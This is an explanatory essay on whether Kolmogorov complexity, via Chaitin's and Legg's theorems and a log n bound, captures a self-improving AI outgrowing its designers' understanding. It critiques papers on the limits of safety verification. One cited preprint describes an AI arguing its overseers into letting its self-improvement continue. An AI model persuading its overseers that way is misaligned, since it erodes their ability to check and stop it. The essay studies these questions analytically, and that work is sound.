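# Which complexity measure captures an AI system outgrowing its designers' understanding

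## What "outgrowing its designers" could mean, and what a measure would have to show

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system redesigns itself, and each redesign makes it better at producing the next. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) quotes two early versions of the idea, both from 1966. I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once a machine could design better machines. John von Neumann thought that automata above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves, but that below that size the process would only degenerate. Many later writers also connect self-improvement to complexity. They worry because they expect a self-improving system to grow too complex for its makers to understand, predict or check.

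People who say that an AI system's complexity has outgrown its designers' understanding seldom say which kind of complexity they mean. Computer scientists have several exact definitions, including Kolmogorov complexity, logical depth, sophistication and epiplexity, and two of these can rank the same pair of objects in opposite orders. A system could outgrow its designers' understanding by one measure without becoming any more complex by another, so the claim is vague until someone picks the measure.

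### One claim, three readings

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the claim in a series of papers. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, he writes that a system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex. A program that could analyse itself completely at the start might lose that ability by improving. The paper compares this to a squirrel, which lacks the mental capacity to understand how a squirrel's brain works.

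Several 2026 preprints state related claims mathematically. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed proof system can certify every compliant behaviour above some level of complexity. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can tell whether a certified safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a similar limit for lists of permitted programs. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how people who approve each step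 of an AI's self-improvement may lose track of the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

These are different worries, and Yampolskiy mixes them in the obstacles he lists alongside the squirrel example. The first obstacle is a lack of room for information, since a system needs all its memory to model itself and has none left to record the result. The second is a lack of computing time, since a system may be unable to predict its own behaviour without running through it. The third is a lack of proof, since by Löb's theorem a sufficiently expressive formal system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

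The first sense of "outgrowing" concerns information. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that a human can never fully understand some minds, because a human mind has finitely many possible states and other minds can have far more. But a system with more states isn't necessarily harder to understand. A binary counter with enough digits has more possible states than any brain, yet a beginner can understand it completely because one short rule generates every state. The paper's argument about explanations is better. If a bank's network weighs a hundred facts about each loan applicant, an explanation that lists all hundred with their weights is a copy of the network and enlightens nobody, while one that names the top two leaves out 98 others that also counted. Some models have no exact description shorter than themselves, so any explanation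 of them must be either as long as the model or inexact. This argument depends on the length of the shortest exact description rather than the number of states.

Memory is also less of an obstacle to self-study than it seems. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain and use a complete copy of its own text, and the proof by Moser and colleagues depends on programs that do so. Designers are in an even better position to study the system because they are outside it and have their own memory.

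Designers could also have the whole program, short enough to read in an afternoon, and still be unable to say what it will do without running it for longer than they can wait. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to learn what some programs do is to run them. The paper also gives a short proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart. The proof holds only when the predictor's time is limited. Given the code, the inputs, and unlimited time and paper, a person could work out every decision by hand without being as smart as the system.

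Designers can still know a good deal about a system that is unpredictable in this sense. The developers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, did not know which moves it would make, but they could correctly predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when small details are ignored. Under what Yampolskiy calls Vinge's Principle, an agent that designs a smarter agent has to approve the design without knowing the smarter agent's exact future actions.

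A proof would serve, but the remaining worry is that no proof of the system's properties is available to its designers. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, reaches this conclusion through a regress. Whoever checks a proof may err, so someone must check the checker, and so on without end. The regress is real, but it applies to every proof, even in school arithmetic, so it cannot mark the point at which an AI system outgrows its designers' understanding. Pérez-Acle has a sharper example. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long, so it contains very little information, and anyone can follow each step. But it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

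### Programs and the length of descriptions

The information reading has a standard mathematical form. A program is a string of bits that a machine executes, and a universal machine is one that can run any program written for any other machine, once it has a suitable translator. Fix a universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt, with no limit on running time:

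K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of program p. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares it to the size of a compressed file, with the difference that only the decompressor matters and nobody has to say how to find the compressed version. Since anyone can write a neural network's weights, a book or a program's source code as a string of bits, K applies to all of them. (Shen writes C and keeps K for a variant whose programs mark their own ends. The two differ by a logarithmic term at most.)

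*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the example of the pair "01" repeated n times. A program that prints this string needs a fixed instruction to repeat the pair, plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. With a million repetitions, the string is two million bits long, while writing n takes 20 bits.

K depends on the machine, but only up to a constant. If machine V has a short program for x, machine U can run the same program with a translator from V's language to U's placed in front of it. Shen compares this to a self-extracting archive, which carries its own decompressor. K on U therefore exceeds K on V by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The constant can be large, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility*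 warns, so K is almost uninformative for a string of twenty bits. For a file of many billions of bits, the constant hardly matters if the translator is of ordinary size. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, adds that the definition has to exclude some universal machines, such as one that accepts a program only if it is written out twice, which doubles every value of K.

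The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Shen gives the example of sending a text x to a friend who already has a similar text y, in which case a list of changes is enough. For a self-improving system, it is natural to use K(new version | old version), the number of bits that an update adds to the old version.

The conditional form of K helps with a disputed example. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) holds that understanding a decision means breaking it into steps, each with a K below some human limit. It cites Move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a mistake. But a Go board has 361 points, so nine bits are enough to specify any move. Given AlphaGo's program, the position and any random numbers the program used,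 K of the move is close to zero, because "run the program" describes it. The experts lacked the result of a long search, which is a matter of computation. Their surprise does not show whether a readable chain of reasons for the move exists.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million. Writing the number one million takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long, yet it prints a string that by definition has no program of a million bits or fewer. This is a version of the Berry paradox about the smallest number that twelve English words cannot define. K is uncomputable because some programs never halt and no general method can tell which, so we can't find the shortest program that prints x by running all the short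 ones.

However, K can be approximated from above. Vitányi explains that one can run every program up to roughly the length of x for a limited number of steps, note the length of the shortest one that has printed x, and then repeat with a higher limit. The estimate eventually falls to K(x), but we can't tell when it has done so. An ordinary compressor also gives an upper bound, but that bound can be far too high. For example, a compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print as many of them as one likes. Proving that K is at least some large number is harder, in a sense that a theorem of Gregory Chaitin makes precise.

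For typical strings, though, a counting argument shows that K is high. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. A string with no description much shorter than itself is called incompressible, and a long run of coin tosses will almost certainly produce one. So a string can have high K without any design, learning or purpose behind it. Yampolskiy quotes Hernández-Orallo and colleagues as saying that K measures the amount of information in an object, not how hard that information is to understand.

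### Formal systems, verifiers and closed loops

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a machine can list and check every proof. Shen treats it as a program that runs forever and generates theorems. A formal system is sound if all its theorems are true. A verifier is a person or program that accepts an AI system only on a sound argument that the system has a stated property, such as never taking a forbidden action. A verifier may refuse a system that is not dangerous because nobody has found such an argument.

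Pérez-Acle calls a finite piece of evidence a certificate if a procedure can always check it in finite time, even if the search for it never ends. To certify that a program takes a forbidden action, one gives the number of steps after which it does so, and the checker runs the program for that long. No record of a run can certify that a program never takes a forbidden action, since it may take one at the next step. For many programs, a mathematical proof can certify this instead. The theorem is that no single checkable set of rules can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one.

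Such results depend heavily on covering every possible program. The impossibility proof by Moser and colleagues constructs an update that consults the gate and then does the opposite, so that it is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. Designers do not face all possible programs when they check one particular system that they have tried to keep checkable. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can regain its guarantees if it examines a finite list of proposals and judges each by its behaviour over a fixed number of steps, although the guarantees then cover only the score over those steps.

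Self-improvement is closed if the system rewrites itself with no new data or true randomness from outside, and open if it also takes in measurements, human feedback, fresh text or random bits from a physical source. Whatever the designers coded in at the start, such as the rules of a game, counts as part of the system. The usual example of a closed system is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) contrasts it with systems that keep absorbing new information, and measures what each step brings in by the conditional complexity of the new part given the whole history before it.

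Some authors use "closed" differently. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls a loop closed to the extent that one family of models supplies its own training targets, evaluators and evidence, with no independent signal of correctness. By that definition, self-play in a game is open, because the rules decide who has won. Judged by where its bits come from, the same self-play is closed, provided that the program contains the rules and a deterministic generator supplies the random numbers. The distinction affects which systems the evidence covers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, lists among the sceptics' findings that self-training degrades without an external signal. That finding concerns loops with nothing to correct them, so it does not carry over to a system with a reliable built-in test.

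### Five objects and four questions

Yampolskiy has proposed a complexity measure of his own, the minimum intelligence that someone needs to understand or develop an algorithm. It names the right quantity, but to apply it one must already know how hard the system is to understand. A useful measure has to start from the object itself. Five objects make good tests, because size, stored data, generality, computation and skill come apart in them:

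- A file of random weights: it has the format of a large neural network, but coin tosses set every weight and nobody has trained it.
- A lookup table of memorised data: it returns the stored answer to any question on a very long list, and nothing for any other question.
- A short program that solves any checkable problem by trying every program: it runs all possible programs, a little of each in turn, and stops at the first output that passes the check. Leonid Levin's universal search works on this plan.
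- The end of a very long chain of hash computations: a hash function scrambles any input into a short string of fixed length, and here a computer starts from a string of zeros, feeds each output back in a trillion times, and keeps only the last one.
- A game-playing network grown by self-play: it starts from untrained weights and the rules of a game, and learns only from games against itself, as AlphaZero did.

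Only the self-play network resembles what people mean by a system outgrowing its designers. Each of the others has just one feature of such a system, to an excessive degree.

A suitable measure should give random noise a low score. A file of coin tosses does not outgrow its makers' understanding. They could not recite it, but once they know it is random, there is nothing more about it to understand. A measure that ranks the file above a trained network therefore measures something other than the growth that worries people.

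The original fear is of a system that surpasses people through its own work, so a measure must be able to rise during closed self-improvement, when no data or randomness comes in from outside. But it must not rise merely because a program keeps running, since a program can run for a century without learning anything.

The measure's score would have to track capability. Yampolskiy says the field's fundamental open problem is whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system", but the step from more capable to more complex needs an argument. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* supplies part of that argument by showing that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity must itself have about that complexity, even with unlimited time and data. But Legg also shows there that very simple predictors can learn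 some sequences far more complex than themselves, so the link between capability and complexity depends on which capability is meant.

A complexity score bears on verification if a higher score makes a sound argument about the system harder to find or longer to check. Size is a poor guide to this difficulty. Nobody has been able to prove whether a tiny program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever stop. But if an engineer encloses an enormous network in a filter that deletes one forbidden command from its output, a few lines are enough to prove that the command never gets out, whatever the network contains.

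## Kolmogorov complexity and the limits of proof

The best argument for plain Kolmogorov complexity is that it sets limits that more computing time cannot lift. If a network's Kolmogorov complexity is a billion bits, every exact description of that network in any ordinary programming language takes at least about a billion bits, no matter how fast the computer is.

K also measures one object, such as the network on a company's servers, whereas Claude Shannon's older information theory deals with the statistics of a whole source of messages. *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (Chaitin, 1982) draws this contrast and treats the choice of machine as no more important than the choice of origin in a coordinate system. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Andrei Kolmogorov likewise thought that "reasonable" machines would give the text of *War and Peace* practically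 the same complexity.

Chaitin's theorem links K to what a formal system can prove, and Legg's theorems link it to how much a program can learn to predict. If both links held for AI systems in general, a system's K would rise with its capability until the system was too complex for formal proof. That is close to what people mean by a system outgrowing its designers.

### Chaitin's theorem

By Chaitin's theorem, every sound formal system F that can express statements about K has a number c such that F cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any specific string x when n is larger than c. Yet for each such n, the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

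The proof turns the Berry paradox into a program:

1. Pick a number n. Write a program that goes through all the proofs of F in order and checks whether each one ends in "K(x) > n" for some specific string x. When it finds such a proof, it prints that x and halts.
2. Measure the program. It contains a description of F and the code for the search, which together take a fixed number of bits, a. It also contains the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits if the machine is to know where the number ends.
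3. Suppose that F does prove "K(x) > n" for some string. The program then finds a proof and prints a string x. Since F is sound, K(x) is greater than n. But the program has just printed x, so K(x) is at most a + 2 log₂ n.
4. It follows that n < a + 2 log₂ n. A logarithm grows so slowly that this is false for every n slightly larger than a. Beyond that point, F has no such proof.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses an example in which ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is assumed to have a complexity of 5,000 bits. Let a be 5,000 and n be 6,000. Encoding 6,000 so that its end is clear takes fewer than 30 bits, so the search program is under 5,030 bits long. A program that short cannot print a string whose K is above 6,000, so ZFC cannot prove that any specific string has a K above 6,000.

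Real constants may be larger. Shen roughly estimates that c is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of formal system and machine. If we toss a coin 101,000 times and write down the results, the chance that the string has a K of 100,000 or less is below one in 2⁹⁹⁹, by the counting argument. But if Shen's estimate is right, neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove that the string's K is above 100,000.

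The theorem does not require soundness. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) gives a version for every consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, a very weak set of axioms for the whole numbers. Consistency is enough because any false statement of the form "K(x) > n" can be disproved. If the statement is false, some program of n bits or fewer prints x, and this can be proved even in Robinson arithmetic by tracing the program's run step by step. A theory that also proved "K(x) > n" would therefore be inconsistent.

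The limit applies to one fixed system, and stronger axioms can raise it. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) shows that determining every string of complexity up to n takes n bits of axioms, give or take a constant. In the 1982 paper, Chaitin describes an axiom that would suffice, giving the number of programs shorter than n bits that eventually halt. With that number, one could run all these programs side by side until that many had halted, and then know that the rest never would. But no program can compute the number for every n, and deductions from it would take far too long to be useful.

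The theorem makes it hard to use K to claim that an AI system has outgrown its designers. A hundred thousand bits is 12.5 kilobytes, smaller than most photographs. For any level above roughly that size, nobody can prove by ordinary mathematics that a particular network's K exceeds it. A short program that outputs the network would prove that its K is low, and if coin tosses had set the weights, a counting argument would show that K is probably high. But a trained network's weights don't come from coin tosses alone, so the counting argument doesn't apply to them directly.

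Chaitin's theorem also applies only to proofs that K is large, and puts no limit on what F can prove about the behaviour of a program with a large K. Deriving a limit on proofs about behaviour from the theorem would require some behaviour that only complex programs can have.

### Legg's theorems on prediction

Legg found such a behaviour. His result concerns infinite sequences of bits that some program can write out. K of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it. A predictor is a program that takes the beginning of a sequence and always guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

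A simple predictor can learn a single sequence even if that sequence is very complex. For example, a million random bits followed by zeros for ever has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million, but a predictor that always answers 0 learns it, because mistakes on the first million bits don't count. A random block that repeats for ever is almost as easy to learn.

However, for every predictor p, there is a sequence about as simple as p that p fails to predict. A program can generate it by running p to get its next guess, writing the opposite bit, adding that bit to p's input, and repeating this forever. p then gets every bit wrong. The program consists of p and a few lines that flip each guess, so the sequence's K is at most K(p) plus a small constant. If p guesses at random, the program can estimate p's probabilities and write whichever bit p is less likely to guess, so p does no better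 than coin tosses.

Suppose a predictor p can learn every sequence whose K is n or less. It can't learn the sequence built to defeat it, so the K of that sequence must be greater than n. But that sequence is at most a constant more complex than p, so K(p) must be at least n minus a constant. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore contain about a million bits itself.

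Legg also shows that about n bits are enough. The predictor stores one number, h, which is how many programs of n bits or fewer write infinite sequences. To guess the next bit after the first k, it runs all programs of n bits or fewer in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 bits. It then follows one of those whose output agrees with the sequence so far. Early on, it may follow a program that will later stop writing, but once k is large enough, only the h programs that write infinite sequences get that far. The number h is much like Chaitin's powerful axiom, and no program can compute it for every n. The bits that make this predictor powerful are therefore not facts about language, chess or physics. Legg remarks that the extra complexity needed to predict hard sequences must be special information that observing the sequence cannot supply.

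Using Chaitin's method, we can write a program that searches the proofs of F for one that ends in "p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n", and prints that p. The search program's length is a constant plus a term of order log n. If the proved statement is true, K(p) is at least about n, so for large n a program that short cannot print p. Such predictors exist for every n, but beyond some value of n, F can't prove that any particular program is one of them. Legg estimates that value to be of the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

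(Legg states the result for consistent systems, but this argument needs the proved statement to be true. Consistency is enough if F can also prove that such power requires about n bits. F could then turn a proof of p's power into a proof that K(p) is large, which Chaitin's theorem rules out.)

Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The paper extends this conclusion to reinforcement learners, which choose actions to earn rewards, because choosing well requires predicting which actions will earn them. If real AI systems needed such general predictive power, K would measure an important part of their capability, and mathematicians would be unable to confirm how capable the most capable systems are.

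### The sequences that force complexity

Real systems don't need it, because one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence that some program generates quickly enough. Legg describes this predictor in the same paper, and requires only that, from some point on, the program produce the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that agree with everything seen so far and have written at least one further bit. Then it takes the first of these in a fixed order and guesses that program's next bit. From some point on, a program that generates the sequence will always be among those kept. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Any that write a wrong bit or stop writing are eventually excluded for good, and any that write the right sequence give the right guess. So the guesses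 are eventually all correct, and the predictor's length doesn't depend on the sequence.

The speed condition is extremely generous, since 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. A sequence can force its predictors to be complex only if every program that generates it exceeds the limit infinitely often. Legg notes that an even faster-growing limit would work, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. In practice, nobody can compute the sequences that demand complex predictors, and no AI system will ever gain commercially or militarily from predicting one.

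The obstacle to proof also disappears, because Legg's argument proves that a particular short program can learn every sequence in this enormous class. But no formal system can prove that a program can also learn the sequences outside the class, up to a high level of complexity.

The short predictor is useless in practice, because after 100 bits it has to run more than 2¹⁰⁰ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. Like the short program that solves any checkable problem by trying every program, it trades length for time. Good predictors may still have to be complex if they also have to be fast. Legg points out that the argument about blind spots also applies to complexity measures that count running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. But plain K ignores running time, so it can't capture the trade-off between length and speed.

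### A theorem about safety that proves less than it seems

Hasan applies Chaitin's argument to safety. Each interaction with an AI system becomes a string x, which encodes the input, the system's output and the policy the output must obey. The policy for a self-driving car might set a minimum stopping distance. P(x) is the statement that the output obeys the policy on that input.

Hasan then assumes that compliant strings are common, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least one in every 2ᵈ strings of m bits complies. Since very few strings have a K much lower than their length, some compliant string of m bits must have a K of at least m − d. The assumption is mild, and Hasan is right that even a simple policy can allow a huge variety of compliant behaviour.

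The main theorem is that, for any sound formal system and all sufficiently large n, the system cannot prove the joint statement "x complies and K(x) is greater than n". Hasan's proof uses the same search program as Chaitin's. Hasan derives the corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound, and presents this as a fundamental limit on AI verification.

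The theorem is correct, but the corollary doesn't follow. A proof that x complies and that K(x) is greater than n would include a proof that K(x) is greater than n, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. Compliance is irrelevant to this argument, so the theorem would still hold if "x complies" were replaced with "x equals x", even though a verifier can certify that a string equals itself.

Compliance can be easy to verify even when a high K can't be proved. Suppose a string complies if it ends in 0. Half of the strings of any length comply, so Hasan's assumption holds with d = 1. There are compliant strings of every length with a K close to that length, and for large n no formal system can prove the statement "ends in 0 and has a K greater than n" about any of them. But a verifier can certify every compliant string by reading its last bit, whether the string is 10 or a trillion coin tosses that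 happen to end in 0.

Hasan's examples are much closer to this one than they may look. If the policy specifies a formula for the stopping distance, and the string records the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and the command to the brakes, a computer can check compliance with a finite calculation, which is a proof when written out. The same holds for any policy that a program can always check, and the complexity of the traffic scene affects only how much data the program has to read.

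The input x includes the policy, and for some policies no program can decide in general whether code complies, such as a policy that the code never take a forbidden action. Some true instances therefore have no proof in the verifier's formal system. Someone defending the corollary might cite these instances, but they are unprovable because of undecidability, which has nothing to do with a high K.

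Hasan's recommendation that developers attach a proof of compliance to each output also conflicts with the corollary. If the corollary were true of a verifier's formal system, some of those proofs would not exist in that system.

### When Chaitin's method works

The method works for Legg and fails for Hasan because of what the search program prints. Suppose F proves "x has property Q" for some string x, and the search prints the first such x. If everything with property Q has a high K, a short program has printed a string with high K, which is a contradiction. If simple strings can also have property Q, the search may print one of them. For example, if Q is the property of ending in 0, the search can print the single bit 0 and halt without contradiction.

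Chaitin's method can show that a property is unprovable only if the property implies high complexity. The ability to learn every sequence up to complexity n implies high complexity, but high complexity does not necessarily follow from being compliant, harmless or obedient.

Chaitin's 1982 paper connects this with an older idea of the logician Emil Post. A program can list all the compressible strings by running every short program and recording what each prints. There are infinitely many incompressible strings, but no program can list an infinite set of strings that are all incompressible. Since a program can list all the theorems of a formal system, a sound system can prove only finitely many strings to be incompressible. One can ask of any other property whether a program could list infinitely many objects that have it.

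For many safety properties, a program can easily list provably safe systems with arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity (K). For example, a filter that deletes one forbidden command can be put around a network with any number of weights, set to any values. A program can list all these filtered systems, and one short proof covers them all. Most of them have a K close to the number of bits in their weights, so a high K doesn't rule out a proof of safety. Undecidability still prevents any sound formal system from proving every safe program safe.

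Some definitions of safety would require a safe system to be complex. If a system counted as safe only when it could learn to foresee harm in every possible environment up to complexity n, it would have to contain a predictor of Legg's kind. For large n, no fixed formal system could then prove that any specific system was safe. But this definition requires success even in environments that nobody could compute. If it covered only environments that a real machine could simulate, Legg's short predictor would provably meet the prediction requirement, but it would be far too slow.

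### The dispute over the constant

Chaitin drew a broader lesson from the theorem. In his 1974 paper he set out to measure the information in a set of axioms, and in his 1982 paper he expressed what he hoped to show as a metaphor: ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. This would suit the claim about AI well, because one could measure both the designers' formal knowledge and the system in bits, and say that the system had outgrown its designers once it contained more bits than their knowledge.

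Chaitin later acknowledged that the metaphor is false if taken literally. In *LISP Program-Size Complexity II*, Chaitin (1992) gives the example of the theorem "N + 1 = 1 + N", where N is a large number with random digits. The theorem is at least roughly as complex as N, yet the usual axioms of arithmetic prove it for every N. Chaitin's safer version of the principle is that axioms of complexity k cannot prove that a specific object has a complexity substantially greater than k. Salehi (2023) observes in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* that this merely restates the incompleteness theorem.

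Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the mistake to a confusion between using a sentence and mentioning it. The word "Boston" has six letters, though the city has hundreds of thousands of inhabitants. Likewise, the sentence "K(x) > n" can be short even when n is enormous. The metaphor compares the length of the axioms as text with the amount of complexity stated in a theorem, which are different kinds of quantity.

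A second dispute is about whether the constant c measures how strong a theory is. The 2025 lecture notes put c at roughly the complexity of the theory. The proof shows only that c can't be much larger than that complexity, not that a theory with more complex axioms can prove higher values of K.

van Lambalgen (1989), in *Algorithmic information theory*, had already questioned Chaitin's reading. In Raatikainen's account of the argument, infinitely many theories of different strength lie between ordinary arithmetic and set theory and share the same constant. Van Lambalgen added that nobody even knew whether the constant of set theory was larger than that of arithmetic.

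Raatikainen went further and showed that the constant can be zero. He numbers all programs and defines the complexity of x as the smallest number of a program that prints x. The numbering is a matter of choice. Suppose a program searches the proofs of F for one showing that some object has a complexity greater than zero, then prints that object. Raatikainen gives this program the number zero. If it ever found such a proof, the object it printed would have complexity zero, and F would have proved a falsehood. So F can't prove that anything has a complexity above zero. If F is set theory, the constant is zero for both set theory and Robinson arithmetic, although set theory supports nearly all of modern mathematics and Robinson arithmetic almost none. Other numberings make the constant arbitrarily large.

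*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* answers this with Kolmogorov's remark about reasonable machines. This partly counters the numbering trick, since nobody would design a programming language that way. Raatikainen grants the numberings are bizarre, but denies that any single numbering is the natural one.

The objection also holds for an ordinary machine, without strange numberings. For such a machine, there are true statements "K(x) > n" with n above the constant of set theory. Adding just one of them to Robinson arithmetic as an axiom gives a theory that has a larger constant than set theory but can still prove very little mathematics. Raatikainen gives a similar example with a finite list of true statements about programs that never print anything. The complexity of the axioms is no better a measure of strength. A long list of random equations of the form "n = n" is very complex,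 but every equation in it follows from the single axiom that everything equals itself.

Chaitin's supporters have tried to rescue the principle by changing the measure. In 2005 Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, proposed subtracting a sentence's length from its complexity:

δ(x) = K(x) − |x|

They used the version of K whose programs mark their own ends, which can be somewhat larger than the length of the string. The δ of "N + 1 = 1 + N" stays low however large N is, because the sentence's complexity and length grow together. They proved that δ has an upper bound across all the theorems of a sound theory, so any sentence whose δ is above the bound is unprovable. They accepted that the bound depends on how the sentences are coded, and that it makes no sense as a measure of the theory's power.

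Salehi found a counterexample to the principle. Suppose some sentence S has a δ far above the bound. The sentence "if A and not A, then S" is a few symbols longer than S and about as complex, so its δ is also above the bound. But it is a tautology, so every theory proves it. The principle can therefore hold only if no such S exists. Calude and Jürgensen's own proof suggests that none does, because it derives the bound from the grammar of the sentences, and unprovable sentences obey the same grammar. In that case, no sentence is above the bound, so the principle doesn't show that any sentence is unprovable.

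In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) tried another approach, based on later refinements of Chaitin's theorem. Salehi reports that this approach yields only a weak form of the principle, as Porter acknowledged.

A measure in whole bits also fails for a general reason. Suppose a measure gives every theory and sentence a weight, and no theory proves a sentence heavier than itself. Every weight then lies between that of a tautology, which every theory proves, and that of a contradiction, which proves everything. If the weights are whole numbers, only finitely many values are possible. But Salehi shows that there are infinitely many arithmetical theories, each strictly stronger than the last, so infinitely many of them must share a weight. Designers could keep strengthening their theory for ever, but after some point its weight would stop changing.

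## Whether a program can raise its own Kolmogorov complexity

Chaitin's theorem makes it nearly impossible to prove that a self-improving system's Kolmogorov complexity has grown large. The complexity also grows very little if the system receives no new data or true randomness from outside. Such a system gains fewer than 30 bits, plus a constant, by rewriting itself a million times.

### The log n bound

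Call the first version P₁, and suppose that each version writes the next one and then hands over to it. Nothing enters from outside, so P₁ determines every later version. In the formal model of *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), too, the whole later sequence follows automatically from the first self-improving program. A description of version n can therefore leave out its code and give instructions for producing it:

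1. Read the number n.
2. Rebuild P₁ from its shortest description.
3. Run each version until it has written the next, and print version n.

The length of this program gives the bound:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

The term log₂ n accounts for the bits needed to write n in binary. The program must also mark where n ends, so it gives the number of digits in n before n itself. That digit count takes about log₂ log₂ n bits, and writing each of them twice, followed by an unequal pair, marks where the count ends. The constant c covers the fixed instructions and the rounding for every n.

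In a closed system, P₁ and n together determine version n. For a million generations, log₂ n is 19.9 and 2 log₂ log₂ n is 8.6, so specifying n takes about 28.5 bits. For a billion generations, it takes just under 40.

If a system changes continuously, without clear generations, one can count its steps instead. A computer running at a billion billion steps a second performs about 3 × 10²⁷ steps in a century, and a number of that size takes about 104 bits to specify. A rule can also replace the number. For example, "the first version that scores above 90 on the built-in test" has the same length whether that version arrives after ten rewrites or ten trillion.

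A single rewrite can add no more than a constant to a program's Kolmogorov complexity, because "run this program and print what it writes" describes the successor. The bound for a million rewrites is less than a million such constants, because a description of the millionth version need not describe the versions in between.

### Mahoney's model of self-improvement

Many AI researchers doubted that a machine could improve itself without limit long before anyone applied Kolmogorov complexity to the question. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes how they came to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy" after decades in which learning programs started well and then stalled. They were generalising from those failures, but K seemed to offer a proof that they were right.

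Mahoney (2008) listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. One argument against was that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (K).

Taken literally, the claim that a program cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity (K) is false. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc in which a machine builds copies of itself, each with a model number one higher than its parent's. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines have a K as low as the first one's, so at some point a machine at or below that level must build one above it. The log n bound allows this. Most 20-bit numbers have no description much shorter than 20 bits, so most copies with such numbers are more complex than the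 first machine by about the length of their model number.

Mahoney then defined self-improvement formally in a paper. In Yampolskiy's account of it, a goal is a function G that gives every number a score. A program receives a number t and has t steps to print an answer. It has the goal G if, from some point on, its score never falls as t increases and never reaches a maximum. Roughly, program Q improves on program P if both have the goal and Q scores higher. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if a special input makes it print a program that improves on it, and makes each new program do the same, forever.

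Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth version is O(log n), meaning that for large n it is at most a fixed multiple of log n. This agrees with the bound above, because K(P₁) doesn't depend on n. Yampolskiy infers from Mahoney's result that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

A closed system can't gain knowledge in the sense of learning facts that its first version doesn't settle, such as the height of a mountain or the result of a coin toss. But it can work out the consequences of what it already contains, and these don't count as a gain in Kolmogorov complexity.

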